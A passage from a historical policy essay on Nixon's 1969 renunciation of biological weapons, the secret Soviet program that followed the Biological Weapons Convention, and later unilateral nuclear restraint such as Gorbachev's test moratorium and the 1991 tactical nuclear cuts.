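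A committee of senior officials discussed the draft on 30 October and sent it back for more work. Among other things, according to a summary of its decisions from the Nixon Library (2019), it wanted a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The final version, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the National Security Council on 10 November. A week later Kissinger reduced the biological question to four options for Nixon:

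- keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons
- keep only the incapacitating ones
- keep no weapons, but continue offensive and defensive research
- keep no weapons, and do research only for defence and to guard against technological surprise

Kissinger recommended the last.

### General Wheeler's case and the replies

The council met on the afternoon of 18 November. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes. Nixon began by admitting that nobody in the room knew much about the subject. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the weapons.

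Wheeler said that biological weapons were mainly valuable as a deterrent, but would also give the United States a modest ability to reply in kind if deterrence failed. Without them, he argued, a president facing a biological attack would have to order a massive conventional response or a nuclear one, which could escalate. No other Western country had a program to fall back on. The American program cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, four fifths of it for research, development and testing. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed the plant, reactivating it would take two to three years. The United States also could not easily verify what weapons its enemies had. The Joint Chiefs thought being unable to respond would be a catastrophe, and wanted to keep the stockpile and the option of making more.

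Supporters of renunciation replied that nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack, and that a government willing to risk nuclear retaliation was unlikely to be deterred by the added threat of biological retaliation. To address Wheeler's worry about escalation, DuBridge proposed responding with chemical weapons rather than nuclear ones. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents.

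The United States could substitute nuclear weapons for biological ones only because it had never pledged, as China had, not to use nuclear weapons first. Answering a biological attack with a nuclear weapon would break that pledge, so a state that has made it gives up more than the United States did if it also gives up biological weapons.

DuBridge also argued that biological retaliation would be slow. Victims of an attack might not fall ill for two weeks, and retaliation would need perhaps another two to take effect. By then it would do almost nothing to limit the damage, so in the cost formula the loss with the weapon (L1) was hardly smaller than the loss without it (L0). Nobody knew, either, how far a disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic.

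Deterrence was harder to dismiss, because even a slow and unreliable weapon can frighten an enemy. Laird simply asserted that biological weapons had no deterrent value. The council's staff had a better argument. They thought an all-out biological attack was plausible only as part of a nuclear war, in which biological retaliation would add little. They also considered a secret attack on the American population. The government might never learn who was responsible and so be unable to retaliate, which meant that neither nuclear nor biological weapons would deter such an attack.

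Wheeler was right about verification, but that was a reason to keep the weapons only if the American response depended on what the Soviets had. A president who planned to retaliate with nuclear weapons needed to know who had attacked, and the size of the Soviet stockpile hardly mattered. It mattered much more to the people preparing vaccines and detectors, so the case for defensive research was strong.

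Tucker writes that the decision was also meant to discourage poorer states from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". Biological agents were cheap, and the council's staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could make them. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would have added little to the enormous American nuclear arsenal, but a small enemy could gain a great deal from one. If the United States had kept developing biological weapons, it would have advertised that they worked. This may be the best strategic argument for Nixon's decision, but judging by the minutes, nobody made it on 18 November, so it is hard to say how much it influenced him.

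Later in the meeting, Wheeler moved close to Laird's position. He said that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like to see a minimal defensive research program.

### The announcement and Nixon's motives

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and that the Pentagon would plan how to dispose of its stocks. He also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified. He supported the aims of a British draft treaty, a forerunner of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

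The decision was also good politics. Nixon had told the council that "the public relations aspect is very important," and he wanted a statement that would show leadership without seeming careless about security. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, cited by Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved this. Nixon thought it would give the liberals among them something to think about. Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so they probably did not see it as a great strategic sacrifice.

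Congress was already moving to restrict the program. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists a law, approved the day after the council met, that restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological agents and lethal chemical ones. If Nixon had kept biological weapons, he would have had to defend them every year to a hostile public and a suspicious Congress. That job would have fallen to Laird, who told Kissinger on the eve of the meeting that nobody could support biological warfare. The program would therefore probably have shrunk even without renunciation, so Nixon gave up less than Wheeler's description implies.

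### What Nixon kept

The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was much narrower than the headlines. The table combines it with the February 1970 decision on toxins.

| Category | Decision |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating | Give up and destroy |
| Toxins | Give up and destroy (February 1970) |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Keep for retaliation, with no first use |
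| Incapacitating chemical weapons | Keep, and extend no first use to them |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Keep, and go on using in war |
| Biological research | Keep for defence |

The military valued chemical weapons far more than biological ones. Wheeler wanted chemical weapons close to the likely battlefield, and the United States kept its stocks in West Germany. Advocates of chemical weapons also argued that giving them up unilaterally would waste a bargaining chip. In the papers for the meeting, this argument appears only in the debate over chemical weapons, although the Soviet Union was also interested in biological weapons.

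Laird saw that giving up biological weapons, which nobody could defend, could make it easier to defend keeping chemical ones. He believed the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence and was on the verge of losing them. He told the council that the two should not be grouped together, because doing so led opponents of biological warfare to oppose chemical warfare as well. The first instruction in the order accordingly replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with "chemical warfare program" and "biological research program".

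The tactic had limited success. The chemical stockpile survived, but Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who regrets the result, says that Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject and that plans to modernise the chemical stockpile suffered. The United States did not resume producing chemical weapons until Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to allow it. Laird may still have been right that the chemical program would have done worse if it had remained linked to biological weapons.

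Tear gas and herbicides were a more immediate concern, because American troops were using them in Vietnam. Commanders used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of cover, and herbicides to destroy crops and clear vegetation that could hide an ambush. Many governments thought the Geneva Protocol prohibited tear gas in war. Nixon therefore submitted the protocol with a statement that, in the American view, it covered neither tear gas nor herbicides. This allowed the United States to keep using both while accepting a ban on weapons it did not expect to use first.

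The order confined biological work to defence, but allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents needed to work out what defences were required. Some latitude was unavoidable, since nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without studying the threat. But the same experiment can serve offence or defence, and a foreign government would have had great difficulty telling which the Americans intended. Even officials in Washington were unsure whether the new policy still required any secret research. In July 1970 Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff reported this confusion and cited statements by Kissinger himself as evidence of it.

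### The toxin decision

Nixon's November announcement left out toxins, poisons that living organisms produce. Toxins are chemicals and cannot reproduce, so DuBridge and others classed them with chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping. But the Army made its toxins by biological processes. Members of Congress noticed the omission, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered another study.

The stock of toxins was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one of them, an incapacitant, was worth developing further. They still wanted to keep the right to make toxins by any method and to store them. Laird's office took a middle position and wanted research into making toxins by purely chemical means, which American scientists could not yet do.

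In February 1970 Nixon went further than either, renouncing toxin weapons however they were made and limiting research to defence. The military loss was slight, and a narrower decision would have damaged the November renunciation. To produce toxins biologically, the United States would have had to run much the same kind of plant that it had just promised to stop using for weapons.

### Destroying the stocks

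DuBridge warned in December 1969 that foreigners would believe in the new policy only if they saw the government carry it out, and he wanted good publicity for the destruction of the stocks. Laird sent Nixon a destruction plan in July 1970 that covered all the agents, toxins and associated weapons. Guhin told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that the agencies agreed on every phase of the plan. The Army publicly destroyed most of the stocks in 1971 and 1972.

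The Defense Department no longer needed the Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick or the Pine Bluff plant, and Laird proposed transferring both to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Part of Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research, and the Pine Bluff plant became a government laboratory for studying toxic chemicals. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) celebrates the change at Fort Detrick but goes too far in saying that Nixon stopped all biological weapons research, since defensive work continued.

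Converting the buildings to civilian work was a reducible cost in Quek's sense, because the United States kept getting value from them as long as it used them that way. Anyone could see that civilian scientists had moved in, and this was better evidence of good faith than a speech.

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church discovered that the CIA had kept a store of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's orders to destroy them. The quantities were tiny by military standards and do not suggest a hidden plan to rebuild the program. But the CIA had evaded the ban for five years, which gave foreign governments reason to wonder what else the United States had kept.

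### The money saved

The renunciation saved very little money. Laird's plan of July 1970 cut biological research and development from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The minutes are unclear on whether Wheeler's $7 million for agents and delivery systems was a separate item. If it was, the total saving was about $17 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of American defence spending, which was then around $80 billion. The net saving was smaller still, because the government had to pay for the destruction and another department took on the converted buildings.

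This makes Wheeler's argument from cost stronger than his colleagues allowed. If a biological attack would have done $100 billion of damage, an increase of just 0.017 percentage points in the annual chance of attack would have offset the $17 million a year saved by renunciation. Nobody could have ruled out so small an increase. If the weapons deterred anyone, they were probably worth their price, so the financial case for giving them up was negligible. The decision made sense only if nuclear and chemical weapons already deterred such attacks, or if an American program made other countries more likely to start their own.

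The minutes show no reply to Wheeler's warning about rebuilding. His estimate of two to three years was for a plant that the government had merely closed. Starting again would probably have taken longer once the government had handed the buildings to civilian scientists and the weapons specialists had found other work.

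## The secret Soviet biological program and what it cost the United States

Nixon's renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other states signed it in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a large expansion of its biological weapons program, which it then ran in breach of the convention. General Wheeler was right when he warned in 1969 that the United States could not easily verify what its enemies had, so the Soviet program is the obvious place to look for the cost of Nixon's decision.

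### A treaty without inspections

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it at first and insisted on a single treaty that covered chemical weapons too. In August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that the Soviet position might change, and by the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft of a ban on biological weapons alone. Bidgood and Revill think the American renunciation helped cause this shift. They also suggest that the Soviet quarrel with China and the expense of the arms race made better relations with Washington more attractive.

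The two superpowers then negotiated most of the text between themselves and published identical drafts on 5 August 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, notes that they had removed two provisions of the British draft: a ban on research and arrangements for on-site verification. The United States could therefore continue the defensive research that Nixon had kept, but nobody could check whether a signatory had stopped its weapons program. Washington cared more about the nuclear arms talks, which produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) in May 1972, and didn't want a dispute over biological weapons to disrupt them.

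In a National Defense University study of Nixon's decision, Jonathan Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan argue that the renunciation itself weakened the American incentive to demand verification. A government that plans to keep its arsenal until its rival disarms has to know whether the rival has done so. The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviets did, so even an unverified Soviet promise looked like a gain that required no further concession. It was also about to destroy the stocks it might have traded for inspections.

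This is persuasive about American motives, and Nixon's private disdain for the convention fits it. But an armed United States might not have obtained inspections either. The Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors under SALT I, although both sides had enormous nuclear arsenals to bargain with, so the two countries relied on satellites. Satellites reveal little about a biological program, because a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. If Washington had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no treaty, and Moscow could have expanded its program without breaking a promise.

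### What Moscow built

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, when the United States had no such program. By the late 1960s the work had stagnated, and some officers in the defence ministry saw no need for it given the country's growing nuclear arsenal. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of an expansion of the program to the end of 1971, after the superpowers had published their joint text of the biological weapons convention and before they signed it.

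The new program drew on the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and on a new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. If the leadership expected a major war with the United States, it could mobilise at least seven or eight of the plants, which could start producing agents on a scale of thousands of tons within a year. The American program that Nixon closed had relied on a single production plant.

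The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent about a decade interviewing former Soviet scientists and other sources. It describes the program as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has attempted. Russia has said the work stopped in March 1992, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that all of it did.

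### How the secret came out

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals where the Soviet army had a biological institute. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at the institute and protested repeatedly under Presidents Carter and Reagan, but Soviet diplomats replied that the accusations were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and détente. Washington couldn't prove its case without a right of inspection, and it got little help from its intelligence, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call meagre and often dubious for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s.

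Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. In the spring of 1990 the American and British governments formally protested to Moscow and asked it to end the program. Senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times up to July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the program, according to Leitenberg, yet he repeatedly told Western leaders that it didn't exist. The Politburo had been discussing the subject since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". The proposal at that stage was to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the program.

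Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 under American pressure that the program existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but left them in their posts. More scientists defected, and in September 1992 Russia agreed to give the Americans and British access to its military biological facilities. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected that autumn and later published the best-known insider's account. Russian negotiators then argued about the terms of the visits until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to both countries, and under Vladimir Putin the government again claimed that Soviet research had been purely defensive.

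### Did American restraint invite the expansion?

The timing suggests that the American renunciation may have encouraged the Soviet program. Two years after the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union decided to build far more of them, and it could expect a large lead. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that surprise was crucial to the military case for the program, since an enemy that didn't know about the weapons couldn't prepare a defence. An enemy that had closed its own offensive program would presumably be easier to surprise.

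But the people who promoted the program in Moscow seem to have argued that the Americans had not disarmed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, probably warned that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological program for the General Staff, probably claimed that Washington had lied and had moved its program into private companies and universities. Their opponents could cite Nixon's renunciation, so if it affected the debate, it seems to have helped the side that lost. Zilinskas thinks it may have strengthened the faction in the defence ministry that considered biological weapons useless.

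Most of the motives Zilinskas identifies were domestic or long-standing. Soviet biology had fallen far behind Western biology, and its leading scientists needed money to catch up. Ovchinnikov reportedly said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give its full support to one weapon. The old program's bureaucracy wanted to grow, and the civilian biotechnology industry offered good cover. The General Staff believed the United States was ahead in the overall balance of power, and it worried about fighting China's huge population. It also copied new American military technology almost by habit. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military questions and mostly let the generals decide.

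None of this required the American renunciation, but Soviet leaders may still have exploited it. The Soviet papers on the original decision are still secret, and the scientists who have talked were too junior to know what the leadership was thinking. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American program had closed. A few powerful men could have seen the closure as an opportunity while telling everyone else that the country faced a threat.

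### A renunciation that Moscow called a hoax

Many Soviet officials believed, or at least said, that the American renunciation was a hoax. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research and complained that his visit was superficial. Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute for the study of the United States and Canada, later said that the Soviet military would have rejected the American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

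This was a poor result for a serious attempt at reassurance. The United States had even let the American and foreign press watch it destroy its weapons. By Kydd's standard, however, the gesture proved little, because the Americans had given up a small arsenal that they hardly valued. A suspicious Soviet officer could reasonably have thought that a dishonest American government would have given it up too.

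American agencies also undermined their own president's message. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA didn't find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Moscow received these messages while it was deciding whether to expand its own biological program.

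Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, raised the possibility in 2000 that this deception had encouraged the Soviet program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their book and wrote that it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Two years after the book, Leitenberg told Congress that he thought the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He found no mention of it in the Central Committee documents available to him, Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American program, and his interviews with officials and scientists supported this conclusion.

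Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so what they omit is weak evidence about what Soviet leaders had read in 1971. But the Soviet military needed little persuading. It tended to assume that anything printed in an official American journal had government approval, as it would have had in Moscow. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a speculative article about future biological weapons. The false reports probably gave Smirnov better material for a case he would have made anyway. If they did more, the damage came from the United States contradicting its own renunciation, which it could have avoided.

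### What the Soviet lead was worth

The Soviet Union had a large lead in biological weapons for about twenty years and got little from it. A secret weapon can't deter or intimidate anyone, and after 1972 Moscow couldn't reveal this one without admitting it had cheated.

Soviet chemical weapons had more political effect than the biological ones because American officials knew about them. Zilinskas describes how Soviet deception left senior American officials very worried about a supposed Soviet superiority in chemical weapons, which Soviet planners regarded as secondary. American officials knew too little about the biological weapons to be frightened into any concession.

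The weapons' usefulness in a war is harder to judge. The Soviet air force could not deliver them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The targets would have been Europe, NATO forces and China. By 1990 the program had tested new agents, but the stockpile still held only older types. The weapons also probably had little place in Soviet war plans. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts about strategy, and the two resulting volumes don't contain the word "biological". Zilinskas attributes this mainly to extreme secrecy, which would mean that most of the people planning the war didn't know about the weapons.

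A limited war in Europe is the most troubling possibility. Zilinskas, drawing partly on educated guesses by former weapons scientists, suggests that Soviet forces might have used incapacitating weapons against the defenders of ports and airfields. They could then have captured the facilities intact without killing many civilians nearby. NATO would have found it hard to justify a nuclear response, the problem Wheeler had raised in 1969.

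Even so, an American biological arsenal would probably have added little. The United States still had chemical weapons for a limited response, and biological retaliation would have been as slow as DuBridge had said. The arsenal would have been worth keeping only if it made a Soviet attack noticeably less likely.

An American arsenal would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. The Soviet program had continued throughout the years when the United States was developing biological weapons. The United States kept its chemical stockpile, and General Andrian Danilevich of the Soviet General Staff recalled that Moscow couldn't concede superiority in chemical weapons and matched everything the Americans had. A continuing American biological program might also have helped Soviet scientists. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible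 in the American program before 1969, and that the Soviets apparently copied weapon designs from carelessly released American documents.

### Defence, intelligence and the risk of proliferation

The clearest loss was in defensive preparation. The United States had halved its spending on biological research just before the threat grew. Zilinskas judged that all the NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. Soviet scientists were trying to develop agents that would defeat Western vaccines and drugs.

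Nixon's order left the government free to spend more on defense against biological weapons. In practice, though, once a president has renounced biological warfare and signed a treaty against it, his officials will probably struggle to get money to prepare for it. Some of the lost protection should therefore be attributed to the renunciation, although nobody can measure it because the attack never came.

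The renunciation did less harm to American intelligence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe that intelligence as already thin before 1972, when the United States still had biological weapons, so the renunciation can't have caused the problem. But the convention didn't solve it, and the Soviet signature may have made some officials less inclined to look for a weapons program.

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. American and European programs paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, and in return gained access to them. Leitenberg concludes that there was virtually no proliferation. The Soviet program created the expense and the risk, and Nixon's decision contributed to them only to the extent that it made that program larger. If the decision had caused the entire expansion,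 which most of the evidence contradicts, it would have led to two decades of added danger, mainly to American allies, and a share of the cleanup costs, but no military defeat and no known political concession.

### Why Washington never went back

The United States could have reversed its decision. The convention allows a member to withdraw at three months' notice, and the Soviet violation would have been a good reason. For most of the period, though, the government had little beyond suspicions about Sverdlovsk. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union was losing its hold on Eastern Europe, and Washington and London wanted Gorbachev to close the program. They preferred to settle the matter quietly to avoid weakening him. A new American program would have given the Soviet generals a real threat to replace the one they had been inventing for twenty years.

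The American biological weapons program also had few supporters at home. The historian John van Courtland Moon, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, writes that "military men generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons." Rebuilding would also have been slow and conspicuous, which only partly explains why nobody tried. Under Reagan, the United States resumed producing chemical weapons because the military wanted them. It made no comparable effort for biological weapons, which suggests that officials still thought they had lost little by giving them up.

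### Compliance and verification today

American doubts about Russia persist. In February 2012 Putin published an essay that listed "genetic" weapons among those that future technology would make possible, and his defence minister promised to carry out the plans in it. Zilinskas fears that the closed military laboratories still hold the old program's cultures and production methods, which could support a new one, but acknowledges that outsiders can't know what the laboratories have been doing.

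Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the US government's annual reports continued to question Russian compliance. The government has since used stronger language. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* records a later State Department finding that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with the convention. The US State Department (2025) again included Russia in its April compliance report, along with China, North Korea and Iran.

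The convention still has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Christopher Park, in an essay annexed to Bidgood and Revill's study, doubts that transparency could ever prove that a country has no biological weapons program, because so much legitimate research looks like weapons work. He proposes that governments share their military doctrine and training instead, since, he argues, an army can't use such weapons effectively on a large scale without preparing its troops. This would be useful, but it might well have failed to reveal a program as secret as the Soviet one, which Moscow hid even from most of its own General Staff.

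In 2025 a working group on strengthening the convention moved from debating general ideas to drafting text. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that procedural deadlock at the end of the year prevented the group from adopting a final report.

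## Nuclear and space restraint declared without a treaty, 1985 to 2026

Nixon's decision on biological weapons led to a treaty within three years. Governments have since announced other limits on their own weapons without a treaty, and their rivals have responded very differently. The United States refused to join Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985, but the Soviet Union matched many of the American nuclear cuts of 1991 within days. NATO rejected a Russian moratorium on missiles in 2019. In 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and dozens of countries made the same pledge, but none of the others that had carried out such tests did. The responses seem to have depended at least as much on timing and trust as on how much the first state gave up.

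### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing

Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than five months when he announced a moratorium on nuclear testing on 29 July 1985. Safronchuk sent the terms to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985). The moratorium would run from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the new year, and Gorbachev asked the United States to stop testing from the same day.

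Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium although the Americans kept testing. He first did so in January 1986, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, he promised not to test until the next American explosion. More American explosions followed, but in May he renewed the moratorium in his television address on the Chernobyl disaster. He extended it twice more, into 1987, and ended it after an American test that February. Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests during the 19 months in which the Soviet Union carried out none.

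### Why Washington refused

In a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House recalled that Moscow had broken Khrushchev's moratorium with some 40 explosions in several weeks, "the most intensive nuclear test series in history". It also argued that the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, and that the weapons needed testing to stay safe and reliable.

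The United States had begun a large weapons modernization in 1981, including the B-1 bomber and the MX missile, while the Soviet program had slowed. Some American officials believed that Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. A joint halt would therefore have held back the Americans more. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that President Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban only after it could match Moscow militarily.

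Officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. They had some grounds for this, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could restrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

Reagan believed the Soviets had paused nuclear testing in August 1985 because they had finished their tests. This explanation was most plausible at the start, since a government that has just completed a test series loses little by pausing for five months. It became less convincing with each extension, because the loss grows as new designs wait to be tested, but the administration's position on a moratorium didn't change.

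The way both governments announced their proposals also did some damage. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 28 July and announced his offer publicly the next day. Reagan's staff dismissed it as a "grandstand call" and hurried to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, so that the White House could announce the invitation before Gorbachev spoke. The Soviet news agency TASS called the invitation a distraction.

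### What Moscow lost and gained

Soviet officials admitted that the moratorium had drawbacks. An American government analysis of August 1986, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* files, collected their remarks. Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's spokesman on arms control, told Budapest radio that a side that stops testing "falls significantly behind", although he thought the political benefits outweighed the damage. The commentator Aleksandr Bovin praised the moratorium on Soviet television but added that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it."

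These officials had a reason to stress the sacrifice, since a gesture without one would have impressed nobody abroad. But the unease at home was probably real. Gorbachev gave two televised speeches assuring Soviet citizens that he would not endanger their security, and mentioned worried letters from the public. The day after the second speech, party leaders summoned the heads of the Soviet media to tell them how to present the decision.

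The Soviet Union probably lost little militarily by pausing its tests. It kept its whole arsenal and could resume testing at any time, as it did in 1987. The pause delayed a few designs, but that probably did not make an American attack more likely or more damaging.

Moscow did not get the joint halt it had asked for, but American and Soviet testing experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal negotiations followed. In 1988 the two countries ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of nuclear tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped bring this about. But Reagan had wanted better verification of those two treaties from the start, so the talks moved towards the American agenda rather than the Soviet one.

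Gorbachev also improved his country's reputation. Historians whom Bidgood and Revill cite believe that his persistence wore down Western distrust and impressed the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. This partly supports GRIT, Osgood's strategy of small unrewarded steps. A long run of restraint softened opinion but did not persuade the US government to stop testing.

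### The cuts of 1991

The 1991 initiatives mainly concerned short-range or "tactical" nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, battlefield missiles and bombs for use at sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* explained at the time that the United States had developed them chiefly to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and conventional weapons. By the summer of 1991 the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved. The same newspaper's *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* added that conventional explosives could by then do almost everything tactical weapons had been designed to do.

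Soviet tactical nuclear weapons became more dangerous in August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left Washington worried about who controlled the thousands of nuclear shells scattered across the Soviet Union. So President George H. W. Bush wanted the Soviets to lock up or destroy their tactical weapons more than he wanted to keep American ones.

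Defense Secretary Dick Cheney first proposed removing only weapons carried at sea, and Bush sent him back for something broader. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would:

- bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons
- remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft
- take its strategic bombers off alert, along with the long-range missiles it was already due to scrap
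- cancel several new missiles

He promised to do all this regardless of what Moscow did, and invited the Soviets to take similar steps. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert, although his figures included some missiles the Soviets had already deactivated, according to a CIA paper reposted in *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (Greenewald, 2018). Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet commitments for Russia in January 1992.

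Soviet leaders had much the same motives as Bush. According to Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Soviet leaders worried particularly about losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. They also needed money, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, or $263 million. Gorbachev's circle had to persuade many senior officials that the American offer was genuine.

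NTI, a research organisation in Washington, says that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* reports that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. Most of that fall came from the tactical cuts, and part came from the START treaty of July 1991, which limited long-range weapons.

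Gorbachev's reply also included a new one-year halt to nuclear testing, much like the one Moscow had declared in 1985. The Cold War had ended since then, and this time the United States followed. The Soviet moratorium prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American one, which Bush signed into law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has observed a moratorium ever since.

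### Did the cuts leave Russia ahead?

Russia now has far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, roughly 1,500 warheads to about 200 by recent Federation of American Scientists estimates. The American weapons are all bombs dropped from aircraft. Critics blame the 1991 initiatives for this gap. They argue that the United States disarmed and trusted Russia to do the same, and that Russia can now threaten limited nuclear use in a European war knowing that the United States has few comparable weapons to respond with.

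The two governments made political promises without inspections, so outsiders have struggled to establish how far each has complied, according to NTI. But a treaty with inspections would almost certainly have come too late to address the danger that worried Bush. START had taken about a decade to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after his speech.

Whether the initiatives caused the gap is less clear. The United States would probably have given up most of the weapons anyway. Its allies were already pressing it to remove those in Europe, and it had dropped its plans to modernize its nuclear shells and short-range missiles. Russia now relies on nuclear weapons to offset stronger conventional forces in Europe, as NATO did during the Cold War, so it has a reason to keep tactical weapons regardless of American promises. Without the 1991 exchange, it might well have kept more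 of them.

The critics have a better case on nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines, but the decision that matters for those weapons came later. Bush took them off American vessels only in "normal circumstances". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he implicitly kept the right to put them back in a crisis. Sokov and Potter write that the United States kept many of the cruise missile warheads in storage until it judged them redundant in a 2010 policy review and retired them. For nearly twenty years, the United States could have reversed this part of the renunciation fairly easily.

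The United States retired its nuclear sea-launched cruise missile in 2010, and reversing that decision has been slow. The first Trump administration proposed a new one in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept the program going, and the Navy does not expect to have the missile before the 2030s. By then, the United States will have gone well over a decade without a weapon it once had in storage. If it needs the missile during that time, the 2010 retirement will have been a serious mistake.

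### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

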